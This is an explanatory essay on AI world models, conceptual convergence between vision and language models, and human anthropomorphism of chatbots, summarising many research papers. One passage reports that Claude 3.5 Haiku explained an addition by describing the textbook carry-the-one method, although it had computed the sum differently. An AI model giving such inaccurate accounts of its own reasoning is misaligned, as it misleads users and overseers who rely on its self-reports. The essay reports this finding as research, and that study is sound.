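F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, the law also applies to falling apples and tides.

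In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could make the same step. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of correct forces and had it predict the rest. They reasoned that a system that already represented Newton's mechanics would need only a few examples, as a physicist would.

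The force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), doesn't depend on distance. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The researchers also gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and developers have since released much more capable models, so the test is weak evidence about what language models can do now.

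In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to the way the original network received coordinates, each as one of 7,000 tokens. The network had to learn that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have found a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added random errors to the past positions during training so that it learned to recover from small mistakes.

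What the new network learned depended on how much of the past it could use. With 100 earlier positions, it represented the length and width of the ellipse almost perfectly. With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly instead. Two positions are enough because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last step, which gives the first two terms. Gravity supplies the acceleration. A network that sees only two positions has little data for fitting an ellipse, and using the force is a simpler way to predict the next position.

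So this kind of network can represent a force, but training it to predict orbits doesn't guarantee that it will. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately, so nothing in its training favoured Newton's law over Kepler's. Liu and colleagues could choose the right restriction because they already knew Newton's law. Their simulated suns also all had the same pull, so the network never had to learn how mass affects gravity.

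### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

Most of what people know about the world is less exact than orbits or street maps. For example, they know that cooling a drink with snow is unusual but possible, and that cooling one with fire is impossible. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models represent such distinctions. The team, led from Brown University, presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2026.

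They used sentences of four kinds. Cooling a drink with ice is likely, with snow unlikely, with fire impossible and with yesterday nonsensical. For each pair of categories, they proceeded as follows:

1. They gave a model matching sentences from the two categories and recorded its activations at the final full stop.
2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. This gave a direction in the model's internal space, for instance from impossible to unlikely.
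3. They took new pairs of sentences and checked which sentence lay further along that direction.

The 11 models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to a model with 13 billion parameters. Those with at least 2 billion parameters did clearly better than the smaller ones. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* reports roughly 85% accuracy in distinguishing even the most similar categories, such as unlikely and impossible, where guessing would get 50%.

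Two findings count against the simpler explanation that impossible sentences are just ones people rarely write. The researchers estimated that the four kinds of sentence used to find the directions were about equally common in text. In models above the threshold, the internal directions also separated the categories at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better.

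The directions also helped to predict how far people would disagree. The researchers fitted a formula to people's answers about other events and used it to predict the share who would call a new event possible. These are the results for one model, Gemma 2 9B:

| Staying awake for | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
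| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Models learned to separate nonsense from the other categories first, and to separate unlikely events from impossible ones last. Young children also have trouble with that distinction.

Lepori thinks the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". They have at least learned to distinguish what can happen from what people usually mention. But a model could represent that fire can't cool a drink without representing why, and the experiment doesn't show whether these models represent the reason. The evidence that these directions affect what a model writes is also preliminary. A stronger test would use physical situations that nobody has described and check whether the model still distinguishes possible events from impossible ones.

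### The sum and the story about the sum

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the answer at around 92, and the other computes only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. The method works as long as the estimate is close enough, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

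When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. This explanation imitated the way textbooks describe addition, but the model had found the sum using a different procedure, which it learned in training and which few textbooks teach. A model can therefore imitate descriptions in one sentence and work something out in another, even within the same conversation.

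Researchers also disagree about whether Centaur, a language model, reaches humanlike answers by humanlike methods. Its developers took an existing model and trained it further on more than 10 million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models in nearly all the experiments, and its developers presented it as a step towards a general theory of the mind. Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers replied that it can do things no person can. In a test of short-term memory, for example, it could recall hundreds of digits, while people manage about seven.

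Centaur could predict people's choices well by picking up regularities in the data that have nothing to do with how people make those choices, just as a tide table predicts high water without representing the Moon. The developers also reported that the extra training brought Centaur's internal representations closer to measurements of human brain activity. This result is more relevant than its predictions to whether Centaur works the way people do, but two systems can represent similar information and still use it differently.

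### Fractured understanding

The philosopher David Freeborn, in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks that neural networks often do understand, but in fragments. A network may succeed on one task and then fail on a closely related one, which can lead people to conclude either that it must understand something or that it can't understand anything.

Freeborn first separates understanding from memorization by asking whether a system has a shorter description of its data than a complete list. In symbols, a hypothesis H about data D compresses the data if

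L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is the length of a description in bits and L(D | H) is what remains to be described once H is known. Suppose that 1,000 positions of a planet take 20 bits each, or 20,000 in all. If an ellipse takes 200 bits to specify and each position then needs a 5-bit correction, the total is only 5,200. Compression isn't enough, though, because a system can compress its data by relying on the wrong pattern. A classifier that identifies elephants by their skin does this, and fails on a cat with elephant skin.

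Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that networks often find real patterns, but their understanding differs from the scientific ideal. Their internal categories often don't match the natural variables of the thing they represent, and their abilities come from many parts that each work locally, rather than from a few principles that apply everywhere. This is partly because many common networks approximate a smooth curve with many flat pieces, which can fit very closely where there are training data and go badly wrong elsewhere. In one experiment that Freeborn cites, a network trained on even numbers to return its input did so for similar even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones.

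The orbit predictor, with its different law for each sample, fits this description well. So do the Othello-playing networks that Vafa and colleagues studied in other work. When the researchers trained these networks further to report the whole board, the reported boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks had kept what they needed to predict moves and lost some other information about the board. The taxi network that learned from wandering fits less well, since it had an accurate map of the whole city and failed because it lost its position.

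Fragments can still produce the right answer together, as Claude's two paths for addition do. Much of human understanding is also local. For example, Freeborn thinks an athlete who can catch a ball without knowing any physics still understands something about how balls move.

Freeborn mostly does not discuss language models, because they raise two separate questions: whether they understand language, and whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the world it describes. The hypothesis is therefore a reasonable guess about language models, but it still needs evidence from them.

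### What new proofs rule out

In 2026, AI systems helped prove mathematical statements that had been open for decades or longer, and computers have checked much of this work line by line. The most famous of these proofs is that of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, according to Williams. These results are strong evidence against some theories of imitation but have little bearing on others.

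They show that language models can do more than repeat or lightly rearrange what people have written, since nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to copy. They also show that the models' mathematics is more than prose that sounds right, because a program that checks proofs rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, however well it is written.

A correct proof doesn't rule out the theory that a model works by combining many rules of thumb. A system with enough good ones can propose steps, discard those that the checker rejects and eventually reach a proof. This is more than imitation, because somebody or something has to choose promising steps from among an enormous number of useless ones. But we can't tell from a correct proof how the system chose, just as we couldn't tell from the answer 95 how Claude had added. A mathematician also worked on the Riemann hypothesis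 proof, and we can't tell from the finished version who contributed which idea.

Checking a proof also differs from understanding it. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know not only whether each step is correct but also why the steps come in that order. The paper's example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 = 4 + 9. Many mathematicians can easily verify the proof but struggle to understand it.

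For them, understanding a proof includes picking out the key step, explaining why someone would think of it, and outlining the strategy. A model can be asked to do all this, but it might give another textbook explanation, as it did with carrying the one. It would be more convincing if the model could apply the key idea of its proof to a different problem, and if researchers could find the same internal representation in use in both.

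### Dominoes and spectral lines

Gupta and Pruthi mainly argue that having a world model is not the same as understanding the world as people do. They define a world model as a representation of objects, their states and the rules by which the states change. They argue that finding one inside an AI system wouldn't settle whether the system has humanlike understanding, but they don't claim that AI systems can't understand anything.

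One of their examples comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Imagine a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone sets up a row of 641 dominoes and tips the first. Chains of falling dominoes then test possible divisors. If one divides 641, the dominoes along one track fall, and if none does, those along another track fall.

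Suppose someone asks why a particular domino on the first track never falls. A system that tracks every domino could correctly answer that the domino's neighbour didn't fall, and neither did the neighbour's neighbour. But the best explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't the state of any domino.

Their other example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and give off light when they jump from an outer orbit to an inner one. Bohr proposed these jumps to explain why heated elements give off light only at certain sharp frequencies, when earlier physics predicted a continuous range. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Gupta and Pruthi argue that someone who can picture the jumps but doesn't know the problem they were meant to solve has not understood the theory.

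One could reply that a world model could represent "641 is prime" as well as the dominoes, or spectral lines as well as electrons. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this would make the idea of a world model impossible to refute, because researchers could explain away any failure by adding more abstract states.

The warning is fair, but it doesn't apply if researchers say in advance which state they expect to find. They could look for a representation of primality in a network that predicts the dominoes, change it, and see whether the network then predicts the signal on the other track. They could also check whether the network uses the same representation in ordinary arithmetic. This would be the Othello experiment with a more abstract state, and it could fail. Gupta and Pruthi's argument is stronger when applied to what researchers have found so far, since having a map of Manhattan or tracking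 the position of some discs falls far short of knowing why a theory was needed.

### Beyond mathematics

Success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to the physical world. A computer can check a proof by itself, and developers can use the result to train the next model, but a computer can't check a claim about friction or wet cement that way. Language models are also poor at rating bodily movement, which suggests that people leave out of their writing much of what everyone knows from handling things.

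Some developers conclude that language isn't enough for a machine to learn how the world works. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that machines need to learn this largely by observing the world, as animals and young children do. Several companies are training systems on video for this purpose. These are also called world models, but here the term often means a system that can generate what happens next in a scene. Gupta and Pruthi point out that producing a plausible video is different from representing the objects in it and the rules they follow. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes world models for understanding from world models for prediction, and argues that prediction should serve understanding.

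Video contains much that text omits, such as how a glass tips before it falls. But the networks in the orbit studies learned from the movements of planets, without any language, and could predict those movements very well without representing the force behind them. A network trained on video could likewise learn what a falling glass looks like without learning what makes it fall. Letting a system act and see the results may help, since someone who pushes a glass can find out which pushes tip it over.

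Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would rule out copying. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Unlike the orbit predictors, the model would have to go from observations to the principle behind them. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's law predicts. A system that fits curves could add the extra shift to its predictions, but Einstein's theory explains it. The same model could also attempt Bohr's theory of the atom, since physicists knew about the sharp frequencies long before 1913.

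The test would be hard to run. Developers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data, including hints in modern editions of old books, and far less text survives from before 1911 than language models now train on. If a model passed, it could not have been imitating descriptions of general relativity, because its training data would have contained none. Failure would be much weaker evidence, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to derive general relativity, though most of them understood a good deal about gravity.

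## Do minds with different inputs arrive at the same concepts?

Suppose one network learns about lemons only from photographs and another only from sentences. Both might represent lemons as similar to limes and unlike lorries, because both learned about the same fruit. If learners with very different inputs reliably form the same concepts, a machine could have many human concepts without having human senses.

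### One reality behind the data

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of a lemon and a caption about it are like two shadows of the same lemon, and a network that gets better at predicting either photographs or captions should represent more of the things they show or describe.

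"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that as networks improve, those trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, will represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and larger networks are more likely to find the best of them. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Their proof concerns networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Apart from a constant, such a network's measure of the similarity of two things, a and b, approaches

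log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of their occurring together. If lemons appear in 1% of scenes, tea in 2% and both in 0.1%, the ratio is 0.001 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 5, so they occur together five times as often as chance would predict. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the ratio is the same for pictures as for words, and both networks learn the same similarities.

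Thousands of different photographs fit the sentence "There's a lemon on the table." Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that representations can align only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

### Concepts that the world favours

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth notes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference to anything far away from it. Someone predicting when a sled will reach the bottom of a hill needs its speed, but not the position of every atom. Wentworth thinks that human concepts are mostly summaries of the information that does matter far away, and that a wide variety of minds would learn roughly the same concepts.

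Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each has a concept that fully explains how the two parts are connected. Anyone who knows the value of Bob's concept can work out the value of Alice's, whatever concept Bob uses, if and only if Alice's meets two conditions:

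- **Mediation:** once you know the value of the concept, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the value of the concept from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated parts of the gas. The two parts have the same temperature, and nothing else about one part helps predict the other. Bob's concept therefore has to contain the temperature, even if he has never thought of it as a separate thing.

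"Lemon" fits the theorem less exactly. You can recognise a lemon from its peel or its juice, but a green peel might also be a clue to how the juice tastes, so "lemon" doesn't account for the whole connection between peel and juice. The theorem allows for approximations like this, but it doesn't show how many human concepts come close enough. It also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions about the same observations, whereas a person and a text-only model may have few observations in common.

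Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that even people, whose brains are very similar, have different concepts. Some ancient cultures, for example, had no concept of zero. One commenter found the hypothesis more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which may depend heavily on human social instincts. The reply was that minds needn't all use the same natural concepts. People on a tropical island might have no concept of snow, but everyone who has one would have the same one, because no other natural concepts are very close to it. This claim is weaker than it may appear, since it allows minds with different inputs to have quite different collections of concepts.

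### Counting shared neighbours

To test whether two models represent things alike, Huh and colleagues count the nearest neighbours the models share. For each item, they list the k items whose embeddings are closest to it in each model, then calculate

overlap = number of neighbours on both lists / k

If a lemon's three nearest neighbours are orange, lime and banana in one model and orange, lime and sun in another, the overlap is 2/3. The score for a pair of models is the average overlap across all items. It doesn't depend on how near the neighbours are or on their order.

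The main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision models processed the pictures, and language models processed the captions. For each picture and its caption, the test compared the ten nearest neighbours, meaning the ten other items that each model represented most similarly. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, an average of fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten.

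Chance alone would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so 0.16 is clear evidence of some likeness, but it is far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining.

The score also depends on how many items there are to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found an overlap of 0.135 between a vision model and a language model with 1,024 items, but only 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same picture of a car because there is no better match. With millions of items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

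Some drop is expected, because picking the same ten nearest items out of 15 million is a much finer test than picking the same ten out of 1,024. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories, such as cars or fruit, but arrange the things within them differently.

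One possible reason is that captions leave out too much. Koepke and colleagues tested this on another set of images with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement, but it stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two vision models.

### Correcting for chance

Large models can also look more alike than they are. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that longer embeddings produce more accidental similarity on some measures. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score.

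To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recorded the best match between layers. They repeated this many times to find a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below zero counts as zero. For example, a score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes about 0.14.

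The correction made little difference to the correlation between neighbour overlap and the language models' ability, which stayed near 0.85. But it lowered the correlation for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that models are converging on which things are near one another but not on how far apart things are.

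*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion is too narrow. The study joined all the items in each model into a single tree, using the shortest links possible, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. More capable models shared more links, which suggests that their overall structure is similar, as well as which items are neighbours. The trend weakened when shared links also had to be of similar length.

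Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) then showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also found that correcting the best match between layers can itself remove a trend from CKA, though some of the trend remained when the layers were fixed. The evidence for coarse agreement about neighbours has held up well, but it is still unclear whether models are converging in their overall structure.

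### Translation without a dictionary

If two models really organise texts in the same way, it should be possible to translate between their embeddings without being told which ones match. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn texts into embeddings. They took the embeddings of a million texts from one model and a million different texts from another. They then trained a translator, called vec2vec, to meet several requirements:

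- A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original.
- Texts that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

This is like deciphering a language from books that have no translations. To test this, the researchers translated each text's embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 embeddings from the other model belonged to the same text. It did for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of models, whereas guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time.

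The result is impressive, but it mainly concerns text. Both sets of embeddings came from one collection of English questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%. It ranged from 0% to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, which was trained on both images and text but received only text in this test. The experiment shows that different models can find the same structure in English writing, but not that a model trained only on pictures would find it too.

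### One world or one internet?

Two networks might agree because both model the world, or because both learned from people who had already modelled it. For example, an image model and a language model might both associate lemons with limes because photographers and cookery writers put them together. Koepke and colleagues say the coarse agreement they found is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to make systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

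Some of the similarity between models doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a similarity measure, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and data. But these models all received text, and even an untrained network tends to turn similar inputs into similar outputs. That tendency can't explain why a vision model and a language model agree, since a picture of a lemon and the word "lemon" have nothing in common as inputs.

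Systems could also agree on the wrong things. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that the easiest features to learn may dominate every system's representations, whether or not they matter most to what the system does. It also allows for a more optimistic explanation, that there are real limits on the solutions learning systems can reach. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. Two networks could match on which inputs they represent as most similar, yet both represent how people depict lemons rather than lemons themselves.

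In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to the Platonic hypothesis. They think systems represent things alike to the extent that they have similar data, senses, goals and other constraints. A network that identifies dog breeds and one that finds tumours learn different features, but neither has a worse model of the world. On the Platonic view, such differences should shrink as systems become more general and capable, but Bosch and colleagues expect many to remain because they are useful. Their view still allows for widely shared concepts, since eyes, whiskers and echoes can all reveal a solid obstacle.

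The evidence fits this view at least as well as the Platonic one. Vision and language models agree most about broad categories, which matter for almost any task, and least about details that only one of them receives. Models can also resemble one another more than they resemble people, as language models do in their free associations. A fairer test would compare systems trained on data that people had not selected or described.

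### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, came close to meeting that requirement in one narrow domain, chess. It learned by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games to copy, and became much stronger than any person. If the game itself makes certain concepts useful, AlphaZero should have found many of the ones that chess players use, and it might also have found some they had missed.

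In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the chess system AlphaZero for concepts unfamiliar to human players. They looked for directions in its internal space that distinguished its preferred lines of play from weaker ones, and kept those that another network could learn from example positions and that were unusual by the standards of human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions. All four did better when they tried a new set.

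With only four players, it is hard to tell how much they learned about a concept and how much they just got used to an unfamiliar style of play. Still, the result suggests that a machine can have useful concepts that experts lack but can learn. The method couldn't show whether experts could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers chose ones that seemed teachable. The grandmasters also already had a lot in common with AlphaZero, including the board, the rules and the aim of winning.

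### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and may not have had a name for what they learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A useful word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to tell people something. "Thing" is too general, and a complete list of a network's activations is too detailed.

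In one demonstration, researchers taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied. These words work as instructions, but people already understand length and variety. It would be harder to teach people a word for something a model represents but they have never noticed. They would need examples in which they could recognise something in common, as the grandmasters had.

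### Could a scheme of concepts be wholly untranslatable?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that it makes no sense to suppose some beings have concepts we could never translate at all. He equated having a conceptual scheme with having a language, and asked what would make an untranslatable language a language. People who believe in such schemes usually say that the schemes organise the world or fit it.

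You can organise a cupboard by arranging the shirts and shoes in it, but not if it contains only one thing. Likewise, a language that organises the world must distinguish various things in it. We could recognise that it does this only if we picked out many of the same things ourselves, and then we could translate some of its words.

The other possibility is that the alien scheme fits the world, which Davidson thought could only mean that its sentences are largely true. But we understand truth in another language through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", which depend on translation. Without translation, we don't know what we are claiming when we call the alien sentences true.

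This leaves room for partial differences. Davidson thought that to interpret anyone, we have to assume they share most of our beliefs, because otherwise we couldn't work out what their words mean. Some of their words may still have no equivalent in our language. We also can't always tell whether someone has a different concept or a different belief. Davidson's example was a friend who sees a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, which is another kind. The friend may have misjudged the position of the rear mast, or may use "yawl" for both kinds.

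A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a larger difference of this sort. Traditional Polynesian navigators picture a third island while sailing between two others, and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists badly misunderstood the concept and took the island for an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary. They could discover their mistake because they and the navigators both knew about boats, stars and islands.

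Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson made reality depend too much on what we can understand. He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not translate a lecture on general relativity, but the lecture would still be about something, and we might be in their position relative to some other mind. This shows that there could be truths we can't grasp. It is less clear that the example describes a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme, since these people could still understand much of what physicists said about ordinary things such as lemons.

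Machines don't fit Davidson's argument exactly. Language models use human languages, so much of the translation between people and models is already done. AlphaZero has no language, and parts of its network could help it win even if nobody worked out what they represent. But researchers identified some of those parts as chess concepts only by connecting them to positions and plans they recognised. A part with no connection to anything people understand might still affect what the system does, but people would have no reason to call it a concept.

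## Why do people attribute human minds to machines, and with what effects?

People can treat a machine as a person even if it doesn't work like one. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described characters, such as a large, bullying triangle that chases the other two shapes. Presumably none of them believed that a triangle could be angry, but a story about a chase is much easier to follow and remember than a list of positions.

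In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw a stronger reaction to ELIZA, a program that conversed by typed messages and, in its best-known version, imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for a keyword in what the user typed, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply, swapping "my" for "your" and "I" for "you". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". The role suited the program because therapists can answer almost anything with a question without seeming ignorant. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

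In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors determine how readily someone attributes a human mind to something that isn't human. The first is what the person already knows. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things, especially things that look or act like people. The second is the need to predict what a thing will do. Waytz and others later found that the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more they thought the computers had minds of their own. The third is the need for company. In one study, lonelier people were more inclined to attribute minds to gadgets such as an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner.

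All three factors apply to chatbots, which talk like people, work in ways few users understand and are available at any hour.

### People who know better

The three factors don't fully explain why people keep responding to a machine as if it had a mind after accepting that it has none. Sheila Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, offers an evolutionary explanation. Until recently, anything that could hold a fluent, responsive conversation was a body that had to keep itself alive. Puppets and recorded voices are only partial exceptions, because each has a person behind it. Human brains therefore came to treat conversation as a sign of such a body, and they still do when the other party is a language model. Knowing what the model is doesn't stop the reaction, just as measuring the lines in a visual illusion doesn't make them look equal.

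As examples of people attributing human minds to machines, Macrine describes those who apologise to a coding assistant for giving it unclear instructions, or feel reassured when a chatbot "listens". Saying "please" to a chatbot isn't evidence of this, since it may just be habit.

Macrine proposes a test with two versions of one language model. One replies only in text, while the other also has a synthetic voice and speaks in the first person. The researchers tell all participants that neither version is conscious and ask them to confirm that they accept this. They then ask whether the system has a mind and measure how people behave towards it, such as how quickly they excuse its errors, how much they tell it about themselves and whether they follow its advice. Macrine predicts that people will give the same answers about both versions but behave more socially towards the one with a voice.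 If their behaviour followed their stated beliefs, or didn't differ between the versions, that would count against the hypothesis.

A positive result would not show whether the tendency evolved, because someone who grew up talking only to people could have learned to expect a person behind every conversation.

### Voices, names and "I might be wrong"

Macrine also predicts how strongly common design choices encourage people to see a mind in a machine:

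| Predicted effect | Design choices |
|---|---|
| Strong | First-person pronouns, a synthetic voice, a face, claims such as "I understand" |
| Moderate | Mirroring the user's emotions, remembering earlier conversations, a name and stable character |
| Mild | Apologies, humour and a casual style |

By this reasoning, a tool that only completes lines of computer code should seem much less like a person than a chatbot built on the same model.

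Some of these predictions have better evidence than others. In an experiment with 2,165 people that Macrine cites, a synthetic voice made a language model seem more human and its information seem more accurate. The effect of first-person pronouns on trust depended on the context. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment with eight versions of an AI adviser, whose photo, name and writing style were each either human or machine-like. Writing style mattered most. A version with a human name and photo but machine-like writing seemed no more human than one that was machine-like in every way. However, the adviser's design accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in people's ratings.

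Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found that people anthropomorphised a model more if it was warm and seemed to grasp how they felt. Its competence predicted how much they trusted it, but not how much they anthropomorphised it. The effects were stronger for personal topics, such as relationship advice, than for factual ones.

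A survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors* found that expressing emotion or reflecting on itself made a model seem conscious more than its apparent knowledge did, although a remark that made it seem more conscious to some people could make it seem less conscious to others. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed publicly that the company's model LaMDA was conscious. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* recounts that in the transcripts he released, LaMDA described having inner thoughts and feeling happy or sad at times. Even saying "I might be wrong" can make a model seem conscious, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. This is awkward for developers, because users also need to know when an answer is uncertain.

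### Seventeen per cent or seventy-five?

Surveys give very different impressions of how many people think AI is conscious. In November 2026, 17% of Americans thought some current AI systems were sentient, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The figure was 18% in 2021, before ChatGPT. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers how likely it was that any AI system already had subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers.

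In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 participants from ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes. They knew it was an AI system, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Even so, 75% rated it as conscious, 68% found it humanlike and 78% found it empathetic.

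The participants may have meant little more by "conscious" than "attentive". When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned how well it understood their point of view, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues, by contrast, gave participants a definition of subjective experience. The results also depend on which countries are surveyed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 3.98 on average, compared with 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

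Macrine would expect people to react more strongly just after a conversation than when considering the question in general, but these surveys differ in too many ways to confirm that. They give less support to her claim that heavy users become more susceptible. An earlier American study found that people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no difference between light and heavy users. The Sentience Institute found that people's tendency to see feelings in AI rose between 2021 and 2023 and then fell back to its 2021 level, even as AI use grew enormously over the whole period.

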